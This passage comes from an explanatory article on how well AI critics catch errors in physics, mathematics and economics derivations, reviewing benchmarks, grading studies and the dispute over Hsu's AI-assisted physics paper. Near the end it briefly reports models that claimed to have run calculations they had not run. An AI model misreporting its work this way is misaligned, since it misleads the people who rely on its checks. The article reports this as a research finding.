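The figure of 12 is uncertain. The reviewers were doctoral students who saw a preliminary review written by an AI model. Two of them independently reviewed 196 of the answers and disagreed on 56, including 22 where they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. The reviewers also blamed the question whenever it was faulty, even if the model's answer was wrong too. On two of the benchmarks, the model had up to five attempts, and a question entered the audit only if the grader rejected all of them. The 12 errors are therefore not an error rate. On the corrected version of HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol still got about 21% of its attempts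 wrong.

Nobody reviewed the 252 answers that the graders had accepted, so the audit cannot show how many of them were wrong. A group that checks its own labels should also review a sample of the cases where the critic and the key agree.

Expert labels also need checking. In a controlled study described in *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, unassisted experts judged claims from long research reports and were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. The paper proposes re-examining both the model's judgment and the label when they disagree.

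The errors that remained after the Yale corrections suggest that a physics test should include mistakes other than slips in algebra. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong in at least three of four attempts. In one, the model found the three symmetry factors the question asked about (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead of the factors. In another, it accepted a claim that a system is superconducting and overlooked a special case that the question allowed, in which electrons cannot move between sites. In a third, it applied a theorem about the centre of mass to fragments of a projectile that can land at different times.

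Ansari and colleagues also ran GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and could not fully solve any of them. Almost every complete solution proposed for problems like these would be wrong, including almost every one that an imperfect critic accepted.

### How AI markers compare with physicists

Universities have a practical reason to test AI models as markers, so some studies compare the models directly with physicists. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, March 2026) compared marks from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with marks from people.

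They separated the size of the marks from how the marks rank the work. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, a marker that gives 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 has the right average and spread but ranks the essays backwards. A rank correlation detects this. It is 1 when two markers rank the work identically, about 0 when their rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

| Work | Amount | Rank correlation with human marks |
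|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 | Above 0.6 |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 | Above 0.6 |
| Physics essays | 275, in 55 scripts | Near zero |
| Elements of scientific plots | 1,400 | Above 0.83 |

Showing the models examples of marked work brought their average mark for the essays close to the human average, but barely improved their ranking of the essays. Comparing only the averages would have made the problem look fixed.

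Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models false solutions to the school and textbook questions. The marks became less accurate because the models deferred to them, although the ranking held up. Similarly, a critic that reads a derivation alongside a published formula may reject correct work if the formula contains a misprint. A test can measure this risk by deliberately including a few wrong references.

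The results for structured questions probably overstate how well critics would do on current research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Pandit and colleagues found that a weaker solver's errors are easier to catch. Although the school and textbook questions were mostly worth one or two marks, all three human markers agreed on only 77% of them. A model's agreement with one set of human marks should be compared with that figure.

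*PHYSELITE* (August 2026) comes closer to checking a derivation. Xu, Gao and colleagues gave 18 models olympiad-level problems and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro grade their solutions. Each judge divided a solution into its main steps and gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The judges followed the solver's own route, because a physics problem often has several valid ones. A solution's score was the average of the three judges' scores.

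The step scores changed the ranking of the solvers. Grok-4.2 got the most final answers right (33.7%, compared with 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Claude Opus 4.6 had the higher step score (49.6, compared with 47.6). The three judges were also among the 18 solvers, so each graded some of its own work, and each had answered only 22% to 28% of the problems correctly.

To check the judges, Xu and colleagues had experts grade 800 of the solutions, and a second expert independently graded 400 of these. Comparing the two sets of grades shows how often two physicists disagree, which limits how closely any judge can match one of them. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high recall, since a judge that accepts every step finds no errors but still agrees with the experts on every correct step.

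### A system that may decline to answer

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested a critic that decides whether to certify an answer. Their system rewrites a solver's answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every step from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a known result, a computation or a fact stated in the problem. Judge models check whether the justification accounts for everything that changed in that step. If the system cannot repair a rejected step, it declines to certify the answer.

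In July 2026 they reported results on 185 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The solver alone had been right on 83.8% of the questions, so a good part of the 91.4% came from the solver. The table sorts the solver's original answers by what Theoria did with the question:

| | Certified | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
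| Solver was right | 97 | 58 | 155 |
| Solver was wrong | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 105 | 80 | 185 |

Theoria declined 22 of the 30 questions that the solver got wrong, a recall of 73%. It also declined 37% of the questions that the solver got right. If these rates stayed the same but the solver were wrong half the time, only about 70% of certified answers would be correct.

A simpler critic did equally well by this measure. Saldivar and Slivinski asked two models to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole and kept the 105 answers that each model rated highest. Of these, 97 were correct for one model and 98 for the other.

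Nine certified answers differed from the answer key, although the questions came from a set that other researchers had already cleaned. A panel of four AI judges agreed with Theoria on two, agreed with the key on one, and could not settle the other six. The true success rate may be higher than 91.4%, but the AI judges' verdicts are weak evidence for that.

Only five of the certified answers were in physics, and four of them were correct. With so few answers, the true share that are correct could lie anywhere between 38% and 96%. In a second test, on 65 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, Theoria certified 34 answers, at least 12 of them in physics. One of the 34 was wrong, so at most one of the physics answers was wrong. This test used short questions rather than derivations.

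None of these physics studies measures how many wrong steps a critic finds in research-level derivations. The Yale audit covers final answers, the marking study covers coursework, and *PHYSELITE* covers olympiad problems. Gao and colleagues ran their SymPy critic on research-level problems but counted how often it picked a correct solution, not how many wrong steps it caught. Measurements of recall on difficult work come from other fields.

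### Natural errors in competition mathematics

Hard2Verify, from October 2025, contains errors that strong solvers made naturally. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Experts judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, and 29 critics then judged the same solutions.

The scores below are balanced accuracies. For steps, this is the average of the share of correct steps that the critic accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects. A critic that accepts every step gets 50%.

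| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step | 86.5% | 83.4% | 70.6% | 56.2% |
| Judge the whole solution | 89.7% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 58.9% |
| Name the first wrong step | 70.6% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 52.4% |
| Judge each step, then take the first one rejected | 76.7% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 52.0% |

GPT-5 was best at every task, but it was much better at telling that a proof was wrong than at locating the first error. The last two rows show that Gemini 2.5 Pro located first errors more accurately when it was asked to judge every step than when it was asked directly for the first error. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the longer task makes the critic look more closely at each step. Some weaker critics did not benefit, so both prompts are worth trying.

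Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a critic tends to reject correct steps or miss wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps found. This mean drops sharply if either share is low. Together, the two averages determine the shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 88% of correct steps and found about 79% of wrong ones, while GPT-4.1 accepted 98% and found only 14%.

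A critic that does well on an easy test can do much worse on a harder one. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model from Qwen scored 78.3 at locating first errors on ProcessBench, but 37.3 by the same measure on Hard2Verify, which has harder problems and stronger solvers. A physics group should therefore test a critic on problems as hard as its own, with solutions from the solver it uses.

All 29 critics are now old. In 2026, the critics that Barkallah and colleagues tested on Hard2Verify found around 90% of the wrong steps, though this took eight runs.

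### Planted errors in economics papers

The fastest measured progress is in economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) describe CRED, a benchmark that tests whether critics can find errors in papers that evaluate government policies. They listed the kinds of error such a paper can contain, then measured how often critics find errors of these kinds.

The first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the September 2026 report, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a critic could find half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

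The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall was lower for papers with several errors, and a solver's draft derivation can easily contain more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had not yet run the test with several errors on all the newest models. The critics' confidence ratings were also too unreliable to use for deciding when a person could skip the review.

High recall is only useful if most of the critic's complaints are real, since a critic that objected to every paragraph would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether reported errors were real, but only for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. There is therefore no precision figure to go with the 99% recall.

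### From planted errors to natural ones

CRED shows that a critic can find almost every error of a known kind when a paper contains one. It does not show that a critic finds 99% of the errors in a scientific paper, because natural errors may be of other kinds and were plausible enough for the solver to make them.

Critics have found a much smaller share of natural errors in tests. Barkallah and colleagues' critic found about 60% of the known errors in mathematics papers. It was a small model and the field was different, so the gap between 99% and 60% does not measure the effect of planting errors.

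Engineering is a closer comparison. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of engineering calculations in subjects such as thermodynamics and mechanics. Three experts labelled every step in 300 solutions written by language models. Together, a program that recomputed the arithmetic and a judge model that read the remaining steps found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions that still reached the correct answer.

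Gull and colleagues also planted 60 errors in which the solution misstates the rule it uses but still gets the right answer. Four judge models each flagged at most about a third of them. Planted errors can therefore be very hard to find if they leave no other trace in the solution. How easily a critic finds an error seems to depend on how much evidence the error leaves, such as a contradiction with the next line or a wrong result. Natural errors in solutions with correct answers often leave little.

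The same project shows that experts can notice faults that AI judges miss. Three judge models screened the programs that generate the benchmark's problems and passed 147, but in the first round of expert review, a majority of the experts rejected 15 of those. The experts also caught every defect that Gull and colleagues had planted to test them.

A group can use both kinds of test. Planted errors let it compare critics, or notice that a new version is worse, with little effort. To estimate how many errors remain in real work, the group needs a sample of its solver's own derivations that physicists have checked line by line.

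### Missing arguments are the hardest to notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how much harder a missing argument is to notice than a wrong statement, using explanations of moral judgements about pictures. They started from sound explanations and either removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Then they asked 800 people and six AI models whether the reasoning contained an error:

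| Change to the explanation | People who reported an error | Errors found by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Step removed | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction inserted | 69% | 70–94% |
| Detail invented | 66% | 50–88% |

About 16% of the people also reported an error in unchanged explanations, so some of the 39% were probably guessing. When Park and colleagues repeated the model test five times on a smaller set, the model found the contradictions every time. It found a missing step in 28% of attempts, and it found only 42% of the missing steps in at least one of the five runs.

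The wording of the prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt | Missing steps found | False alarms on sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types to look for | 79% | 20% |
| Specific request to look for omissions | 90% | 50% |

The list is clearly better than the general question. It is also preferable to the specific request. If 20 of 100 explanations lacked a step, the specific request would find about two more omissions than the list but raise 24 more false alarms.

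Moral judgements are very different from physics, but the same weakness appears in mathematics. Pandit and colleagues examined solutions on which an open critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, disagreed with the experts. In one, the solver claimed that two polynomials were identical but had shown only that they were equal at a single point. In another, the solver divided a proof into cases and left one out. The critic accepted both steps.

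The format of the derivation can help. Saldivar and Slivinski planted 95 errors in proofs from 15 fields, including physics, and used GPT-5.5 in two ways. It either judged the whole proof at once or checked it step by step in Theoria's format:

| Planted error | Number | Found in the whole proof | Found step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 20 | 29 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 18 | 20 |
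| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from finding hidden premises, which are assumptions that a proof needs but never states. For example, a proof that goes from $xy = xz$ to $y = z$ assumes that $x$ is not zero, which a reader can easily miss in ordinary prose. In Theoria's format, the earlier state has to contain "$x$ is not zero" before the step can use it, so the judge can see that it is missing. Nobody has yet measured how well this works on research derivations.

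A test should report recall separately for missing arguments, because the overall figure depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a test contains 80 wrong equations and 20 missing arguments, and a critic finds 95% of the wrong equations and 40% of the missing arguments. Its overall recall is 84%. In the PHYRD problems from published physics, 20 of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong were incomplete or unsupported. If the critic found 40% of those and 95% of the other 11, its recall on these parts would be about 60%.

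## When the critic flags correct work

A critic can also object to correct work, and a dispute over astrophysics papers in November 2026 showed the trouble this can cause. The engineer Casey Handmer said on X that an audit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers, most of them still uncorrected. The computer scientist Greg Durrett replied in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) that many of these were the AI's own errors, which experts had spotted quickly.

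The audit had three stages:

| Stage | Papers | What the audit looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Index | About 150,000 | – |
| Screening | 50,269 | Retractions, text shared with other papers, leftover chatbot text, signs of paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), unfinished notes such as "TODO" |
| Detailed check | 659 | Errors in the science |

The screening found very little wrong. All 872 errors came from the detailed check, which started with the 200 most-cited papers and later added 459 more. The announcement said that the audit covered 50,000 papers, so someone who read only that might conclude that there were fewer than two major errors per 100 papers, when the rate among the papers checked in detail was 132 per 100.

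### Two disputed errors

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the items for Durrett. The first concerned a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about the metallicity of galaxies, their content of elements heavier than helium. Astronomers estimate metallicity from a galaxy's light using formulas called calibrations, and different calibrations can give different values for the same galaxy. The paper reported that simulated galaxies match observed ones over cosmic history. According to the audit, this match relies on using different calibrations for different periods.

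Torrey thought the paper's claim was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he did not consider it an error. He also found the audit's proposed correction almost unreadable and too dependent on a single calibration, PP04. Astronomers generally avoid relying on PP04 because they know that individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey had little reason to defend the paper, since he co-wrote one of the papers that the audit marks as critical of the claim. Claude seems to have found a real disagreement among astronomers and reported it as a mistake.

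Durrett also discusses the fourth item, which concerns a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on simulating supernovae. When a star explodes, the simulation has to divide the momentum among the neighbouring patches of gas. If the star was at rest, the momenta must add up to zero. The audit's objection was that the method boosts each neighbour's momentum separately and so breaks the exact conservation claimed in the paper.

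Suppose two neighbours on opposite sides of the star receive momenta of +1 and −1. If the simulation then multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, the total is +1 instead of zero, so momentum isn't conserved. But the objection would fail if the method rebalanced the momenta after the boost, or if the paper claimed exact conservation only for the step before it. A critic can test the objection by reading the whole algorithm and adding up the momenta in a test run. No such test can settle the first item, because astronomers have to judge how closely a simulation must fit the data to count as a match.

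Torrey looked at only a few items, all from papers he already knew, so we can't tell from his verdicts what share of the 872 are false. Experts could estimate that share by checking a random sample. If they upheld 50 of 100 randomly chosen items, the share of real errors in the full list would probably be between 40% and 60%.

There are good reasons to take such audits seriously. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported that AI agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. Current models are also strong at physics. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test on 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right for an average of under three dollars per problem. And when a model's output contradicts an expert's answer,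 the expert may be wrong, as Ansari and colleagues often found in their audit of physics benchmarks.

### Why most complaints can be false

Because precision depends on how often the solver errs, even a good critic can produce mostly false alarms when few steps are wrong. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 steps, 10 of which are wrong. It finds 90% of the wrong steps and rejects 5% of the correct ones:

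$$\text{real errors found} = 0.90 \times 10 = 9$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 0.05 \times 990 = 49.5$$

The critic makes about 59 reports, and only 9 of them (15%) identify real errors. If a physicist needs 20 minutes to check each report, checking them all takes almost 20 hours, or more than two hours for each real error.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than raising recall. With the 99% recall that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured on economics papers, the critic would find 9.9 errors on average, and the share of real errors among its reports would rise only to 17%. For half of its reports to be real errors at 90% recall, the critic would have to reject no more than 0.9% of correct steps.

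The number of errors that an audit reports is weak evidence of how many errors the papers contain. Suppose each of the 659 astrophysics papers made 100 claims, all of them correct. A critic that wrongly rejected 1.3% of those claims would still report about 860 errors.

To interpret the number of mistakes a critic reports, readers need to know its precision, the share of those reports that are correct. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a GPT-5-based checker that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2% of them. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, so about 3.9 of them would be real if the sample was typical.

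This is far better than the 15% in the example, partly because the papers contained so many mistakes. If they had contained a tenth as many and the checker had raised the same number of false alarms, only about a third of its reports would have been correct. Looking for objective mistakes also helped, because astronomers can usually settle whether a formula is wrong, while a dispute over whether a claim is too generous can go on indefinitely.

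### Why a critic objects to correct steps

Asking a critic to find errors can itself cause false alarms, because the critic may treat an empty list as a failure. In Park and colleagues' study, asking specifically about omissions greatly increased false alarms.

Critics may also reach a verdict before examining the step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the mistakes that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made when checking mathematics solutions. Its explanations were often superficial and seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. It repeated the solver's working without recalculating when it wrongly accepted a step, and presented a matter of style as a reasoning error when it wrongly rejected one.

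One solution gave a rectangle's length as 4 yards and its width as 5 yards. The critic flagged the solver's choice of which side to call the length, although the area is 20 square yards either way.

Differing conventions in physics can cause the same mistake. In units where the speed of light is 1, some physicists write the relation between a particle's four-momentum and its mass as $p^2 = m^2$, and others write $p^2 = -m^2$. Both are correct, because the two groups define the square with opposite signs. A critic whose training data mostly used the first form may report a sign error in a derivation that uses the second.

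A critic may also expect a standard method where the problem calls for a different one. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. The best model solved 97.6% of them, but even strong models often used the standard method when a problem's conditions made it invalid, sometimes despite explicit instructions. The study tested models as solvers, but a critic with the same habit would reject a solution that correctly departed from the standard method. Its explanation would sound authoritative because it would recommend a textbook method.

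Critics also raise false alarms when they lack information that specialists take for granted. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, examined 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Physics papers may be better or worse, but they also leave out much that their readers know. A critic that treats every unstated assumption as an error will object to a lot of sound work. Torrey knew how astronomers regard PP04, but a model that read only the paper and a few of its critics could easily miss this.

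A critic can also raise a false alarm about a step it has no means of checking, as Gao and colleagues' SymPy critic did. The third verdict suggested earlier, "not checked", also works when information is missing. The critic can then ask which convention or assumption the solver used, and object only if the answer does not support the step.

### Making a critic stricter or more lenient

Zhou and colleagues call a critic's general tendency to accept or reject steps its strictness. In May 2026 they showed that they could change a critic's strictness without retraining the model.

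A language model represents the text it has read so far as long lists of numbers called hidden states. A critic checking a solution step by step usually leaves a blank line before its paragraph about each step. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the critic's decision to accept or reject the step could already be predicted from the hidden state at this blank line.

To test this, they took 500 solutions with a known error and had the critic read each one 16 times. They kept the solutions in which the critic had found the error at least once and had accepted the whole solution at least once. They then averaged the hidden states just before the critic correctly rejected the wrong step ($\bar h_{\text{TR}}$) and just before it wrongly accepted it ($\bar h_{\text{FA}}$). The difference gives a direction for greater strictness:

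$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar h_{\text{TR}} - \bar h_{\text{FA}}$$

Adding the direction $d_{\text{strict}}$ to the hidden state at each blank line makes the critic more likely to reject the next step. A second direction, built from correct solutions, makes the critic more lenient.

The change also affected the critic's explanations. One solver had simplified $(x-16+100)-25$ to $x+44$, and the critic accepted this. With the stricter setting, it recalculated the expression and correctly got $x+59$. With the lenient setting, it accepted the solution about the rectangle.

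When the same setting applies to every solution, a stricter critic finds more errors but also rejects more correct solutions. Changing how a critic reads can create a similar trade-off, as it did when Fang and colleagues had one check solutions paragraph by paragraph.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the trade-off by adjusting the critic's strictness for each solution. A small model uses the critic's hidden states to estimate whether the whole solution is correct. If it probably is, the system makes the critic more lenient; otherwise, it makes the critic stricter. It changes the hidden state only where the critic is tending toward the opposite judgment.

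Qwen3-8B scored 2.2 points higher (out of 100) on Hard2Verify with this method than with repeated readings and a vote, and it used a seventh of the computing. The score combines how well it accepts correct solutions and how well it locates errors. The risk in research is that if the small model rates a wrong solution as correct, the system will make the critic more lenient when it should be strict.

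The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of commercial models such as Claude and GPT do not have. They can still change the prompt, for example by telling the critic to report an error only if it can show a failed calculation or a counterexample. The table shows how three settings might perform on the 1,000 steps from before, with hypothetical rates for the first two:

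| Setting | Recall | Correct steps rejected | Real errors found | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 0.5% | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Medium | 80% | 2% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Strict | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |

Changing the critic's setting from medium to strict finds one more error but adds about 30 false alarms, which take about ten hours to check at 20 minutes each. The extra checking is worth doing if the error would spoil months of later work, but not if the next stage of the calculation would reveal it anyway. A group could use a strict critic for a few central results and a more lenient one for routine algebra.

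### Separating the list of faults from the verdict

A critic can find a real fault and still misjudge how much it matters. The mixing of calibrations in the galaxy paper, for instance, may be worth mentioning to readers even if it is not a major error.

It may therefore be better to ask the critic only for a list of faults, then derive the verdict from it by a fixed rule. Hard2Verify offers some support for this, because several critics were better at locating the first error when software derived its location from their verdicts on each step. But the test did not cover how serious the errors were.

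For a derivation, the rule can use the record of which steps depend on which. If a critic reports a wrong factor in one line and a misprint in another, the software would reject the final answer only if that answer depends on the line with the wrong factor. The critic would not need to rate either error as minor, moderate or major.

The rule for rejecting a derivation should count only complaints that have survived a second check. Suppose a critic wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. If a single complaint is enough for rejection, 64% of flawless 20-step derivations will fail. If a second check removes four in five of the false complaints, this drops to 18%. But if the second check also wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real errors the critic caught, recall falls from, say, 90% to 81%.

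### When the solver gives in

In an automatic loop, the solver receives the false alarms directly and may replace a correct derivation with a wrong one. The better the solver, the more this matters. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong derivations and 10% of correct ones, and the solver manages to repair 30% of the wrong ones that the critic flags. For 100 derivations, the effect depends on how many were correct at the start:

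| Correct at the start | Wrong ones repaired | Correct ones flagged | Share of these the solver can spoil before the loop does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 5 | Any share |
| 80 | 4.8 | 8 | 60% |
| 95 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 13% |

A solver that is right half the time benefits from the critic even if it replaces every correct derivation the critic flags with a wrong one, but a solver that is right 95% of the time ends up less accurate if it does this to more than about one in eight of them.

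The solver should be free to reject an objection and give its reasons, and the system should keep the original derivation until the fault is confirmed. A critic that claims to have recalculated a result should attach the code and its output. Ran and colleagues found a few cases, all in smaller models, where a model claimed to have run a calculation it had not run. If the critic offers no calculation or counterexample, the solver can add the missing explanation and leave the result unchanged.

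## A disputed physics paper that AI reviewers passed

A flawed argument that every AI critic accepts is harder to catch than a false alarm, because nothing prompts a physicist to check it again. This appears to have happened in late 2025 with *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), a paper in *Physics Letters B*. The paper proposed a test of whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. GPT-5 had suggested the test, and several AI models had checked the calculations. Days after Stephen Hsu announced the paper, Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the test detects the wrong property.

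### How Hsu generated and checked the idea

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu recounts that the work began when he tested whether GPT-5 understood a paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics that he had co-written in 2014. The model summarised it correctly, then offered to redo the analysis in an older formulation of quantum field theory, developed by Tomonaga and Schwinger. Hsu accepted, and the model's reply contained the equation at the core of the new paper.

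From then on, Hsu used what he calls a generate-and-verify protocol:

1. One instance of a model writes a derivation.
2. A separate instance, of the same model or another one, looks for errors. Hsu's example prompt tells it to "review each equation and each reasoning step".
3. A model revises the derivation, and the cycle repeats.
4. Hsu looks at whether the models come to agree, and checks the result himself.

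GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max did most of the calculating and checking. DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 joined for the final rounds, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. Google's research system Co-Scientist also reviewed the work and agreed with its results.

Hsu (2026) writes in *How useful is AI for research?* that he worries less about calculation errors than about a wrong conceptual leap that a model presents persuasively. His protocol therefore has a separate, sceptical instance review the argument, much as a physicist might try out an idea on a colleague. He uses several model families because they fail in different ways.

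On his podcast, Hsu said that, as a rule of thumb, an idea is probably wrong if the models never agree on it and more likely to be right if they do, though he stressed that agreement is no guarantee. The rule worked when a model suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, a subject he did not know well. The critics kept switching between approval and rejection. After studying the subject, Hsu concluded that the suggestion was wrong, because nonlinear evolution probably invalidates the axioms behind the theorems.

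The journal's referee had asked Hsu to apply the test to a nonlinear theory by the physicists Kaplan and Rajendran, and the models did eventually agree on the result. GPT-5 found that the theory fails the test. Gemini and Qwen-Max first gave answers that Hsu considered wrong, but agreed with GPT-5 after several more rounds. Hsu checked the calculation and agreed too.

### Nonlinear quantum mechanics and the proposed test

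In quantum mechanics, a system's state $\Psi$ contains everything one can know about it, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes. Normally the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. This makes the theory linear, which means that the sum of two solutions is also a solution. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg asked whether nature might deviate slightly from this rule. A simple nonlinear Hamiltonian for a particle's spin is

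$$H = \lambda\,\langle Z\rangle\,Z$$

Here $Z$ is +1 for spin up and −1 for spin down, $\langle Z\rangle$ is its average in the current state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. The Hamiltonian now depends on the state through $\langle Z\rangle$.

Relativity restricts such changes because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Each observer slices spacetime into moments differently, and a relativistic theory must give the same physics for every slicing. Tomonaga and Schwinger's equation lets a physicist push a slice forward at one point without moving the rest. If light cannot travel between two points $x$ and $y$, pushing the slice forward at $x$ and then at $y$ must give the same state as doing it in the reverse order.

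In ordinary field theory, this holds if operators at $x$ and $y$ commute, which means that the order in which they act makes no difference. Physicists call this condition microcausality. If $\mathcal H_x$ is the ordinary Hamiltonian at $x$ and $N_x$ is the added state-dependent part, the requirement becomes

$$[\mathcal H_x,N_y]+[N_x,\mathcal H_y]+[N_x,N_y]+i\hbar\,(\delta_y N_x-\delta_x N_y)=0$$

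The bracket $[A,B]$ stands for $AB-BA$, which is zero if $A$ and $B$ commute. The term $\delta_y N_x$ is the change in $N_x$ from pushing the slice forward at $y$. This formula is the test that came from GPT-5.

Hsu applied the test to three kinds of nonlinear theory. In the first, which follows Weinberg, $N_x$ depends only on an average at $x$, and the theory passes if distant operators commute. In the second, $N_x$ depends on averages at other places, so pushing the slice forward at $y$ changes $N_x$ immediately and the theory fails. The third is the Kaplan–Rajendran theory, in which $N_x$ depends on averages at earlier points from which light could have reached $x$. Hsu reported that this theory also fails.

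Hsu argued that the remaining kind of theory, Weinberg's, also fails, because distant operators may stop commuting once the evolution depends on the state. Hsu concluded that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics violate the condition.

### Oppenheim's objection

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, compared Hsu's three theories with three linear ones. $O$ and $P$ are operators for quantities at a single point, and the table leaves out the integrals over space and time:

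| What the Hamiltonian combines | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities at one point | $O(x)$: passes | $\langle O(x)\rangle\,O(x)$: passes |
| Quantities at two places | $O(y)\,P(x)$: fails | $\langle O(y)\rangle\,P(x)$: fails |
| A quantity at $x$ and an earlier one elsewhere | $O(y)\,P(x)$, with a time delay: fails | $\langle O(y)\rangle\,P(x)$, with a time delay: fails |

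The results are the same in both columns. The test rejects a Hamiltonian that combines different points and accepts one that does not, whether or not the theory is linear. It therefore detects non-locality, although the paper uses it to judge nonlinearity.

Weinberg's local theory passes, yet around 1990 Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown that such theories allow signals faster than light. Oppenheim explains why with two distant particles, one held by Alice and one by Bob. Their spins are in the singlet state:

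$$|\Psi^-\rangle = \frac{|\!\uparrow\downarrow\rangle-|\!\downarrow\uparrow\rangle}{\sqrt2}$$

The spins always point in opposite directions, but neither has a definite direction of its own. Suppose Bob's Hamiltonian is $\lambda\langle Z_B\rangle Z_B$. Bob's average $\langle Z_B\rangle$ is zero, so his Hamiltonian is zero. If Alice then measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's spin is now down, $\langle Z_B\rangle$ is −1, and his Hamiltonian has become $-\lambda Z_B$. Alice's measurement has changed it instantly, however far away Bob is.

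Bob would not notice this change, because his spin points along the z-axis and the new Hamiltonian only rotates it about that axis. To send a signal, Alice can measure along a direction tilted by 45 degrees from the z-axis towards the x-axis. Bob's spin then points either in that direction or in the opposite one. These two cases have opposite values of $\langle Z_B\rangle$, so the spin turns clockwise about the z-axis in one and anticlockwise in the other. After a quarter turn, its y-component is 0.71 in both cases (for positive $\lambda$).

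If Bob now measures along the y-axis, he finds "up" 85% of the time, compared with 50% if Alice had done nothing. With enough pairs of particles, he could tell before any light arrived whether she had done anything. In ordinary quantum mechanics, both spins would turn the same way and stay opposite, so Bob would find "up" half the time in either case.

Hsu's formula cannot show this because it compares small changes to the slice and includes no measurement by Alice. The operators for her measurement and Bob's $Z_B$ commute, but her measurement changes the average $\langle Z_B\rangle$ because the particles are entangled, and that change causes the effect.

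### Replies and further objections

In a comment under Oppenheim's blog post, Hsu replied that the Kaplan–Rajendran theory fails the test, even though its inventors believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument, so the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Hsu also thought the question was worth studying in field theory, since physicists still propose nonlinear theories and general proofs against them are hard to find. On the podcast, he said that a viable theory must pass the test, but one that passes could still have other problems.

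This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it does not support the paper's broader conclusion. Local nonlinear theories pass the test, so the test cannot show that they conflict with relativity. The broader conclusion depends on Hsu's further argument that distant operators stop commuting.

Diósi rejects that argument in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026). The field operators can evolve as in the ordinary linear theory, with the nonlinear part placed in the evolution of the state. Distant operators then still commute, and the local theory passes. According to Diósi, Hsu's version applied the same evolution to the state and the operators, which would make averages constant in time even in ordinary quantum mechanics.

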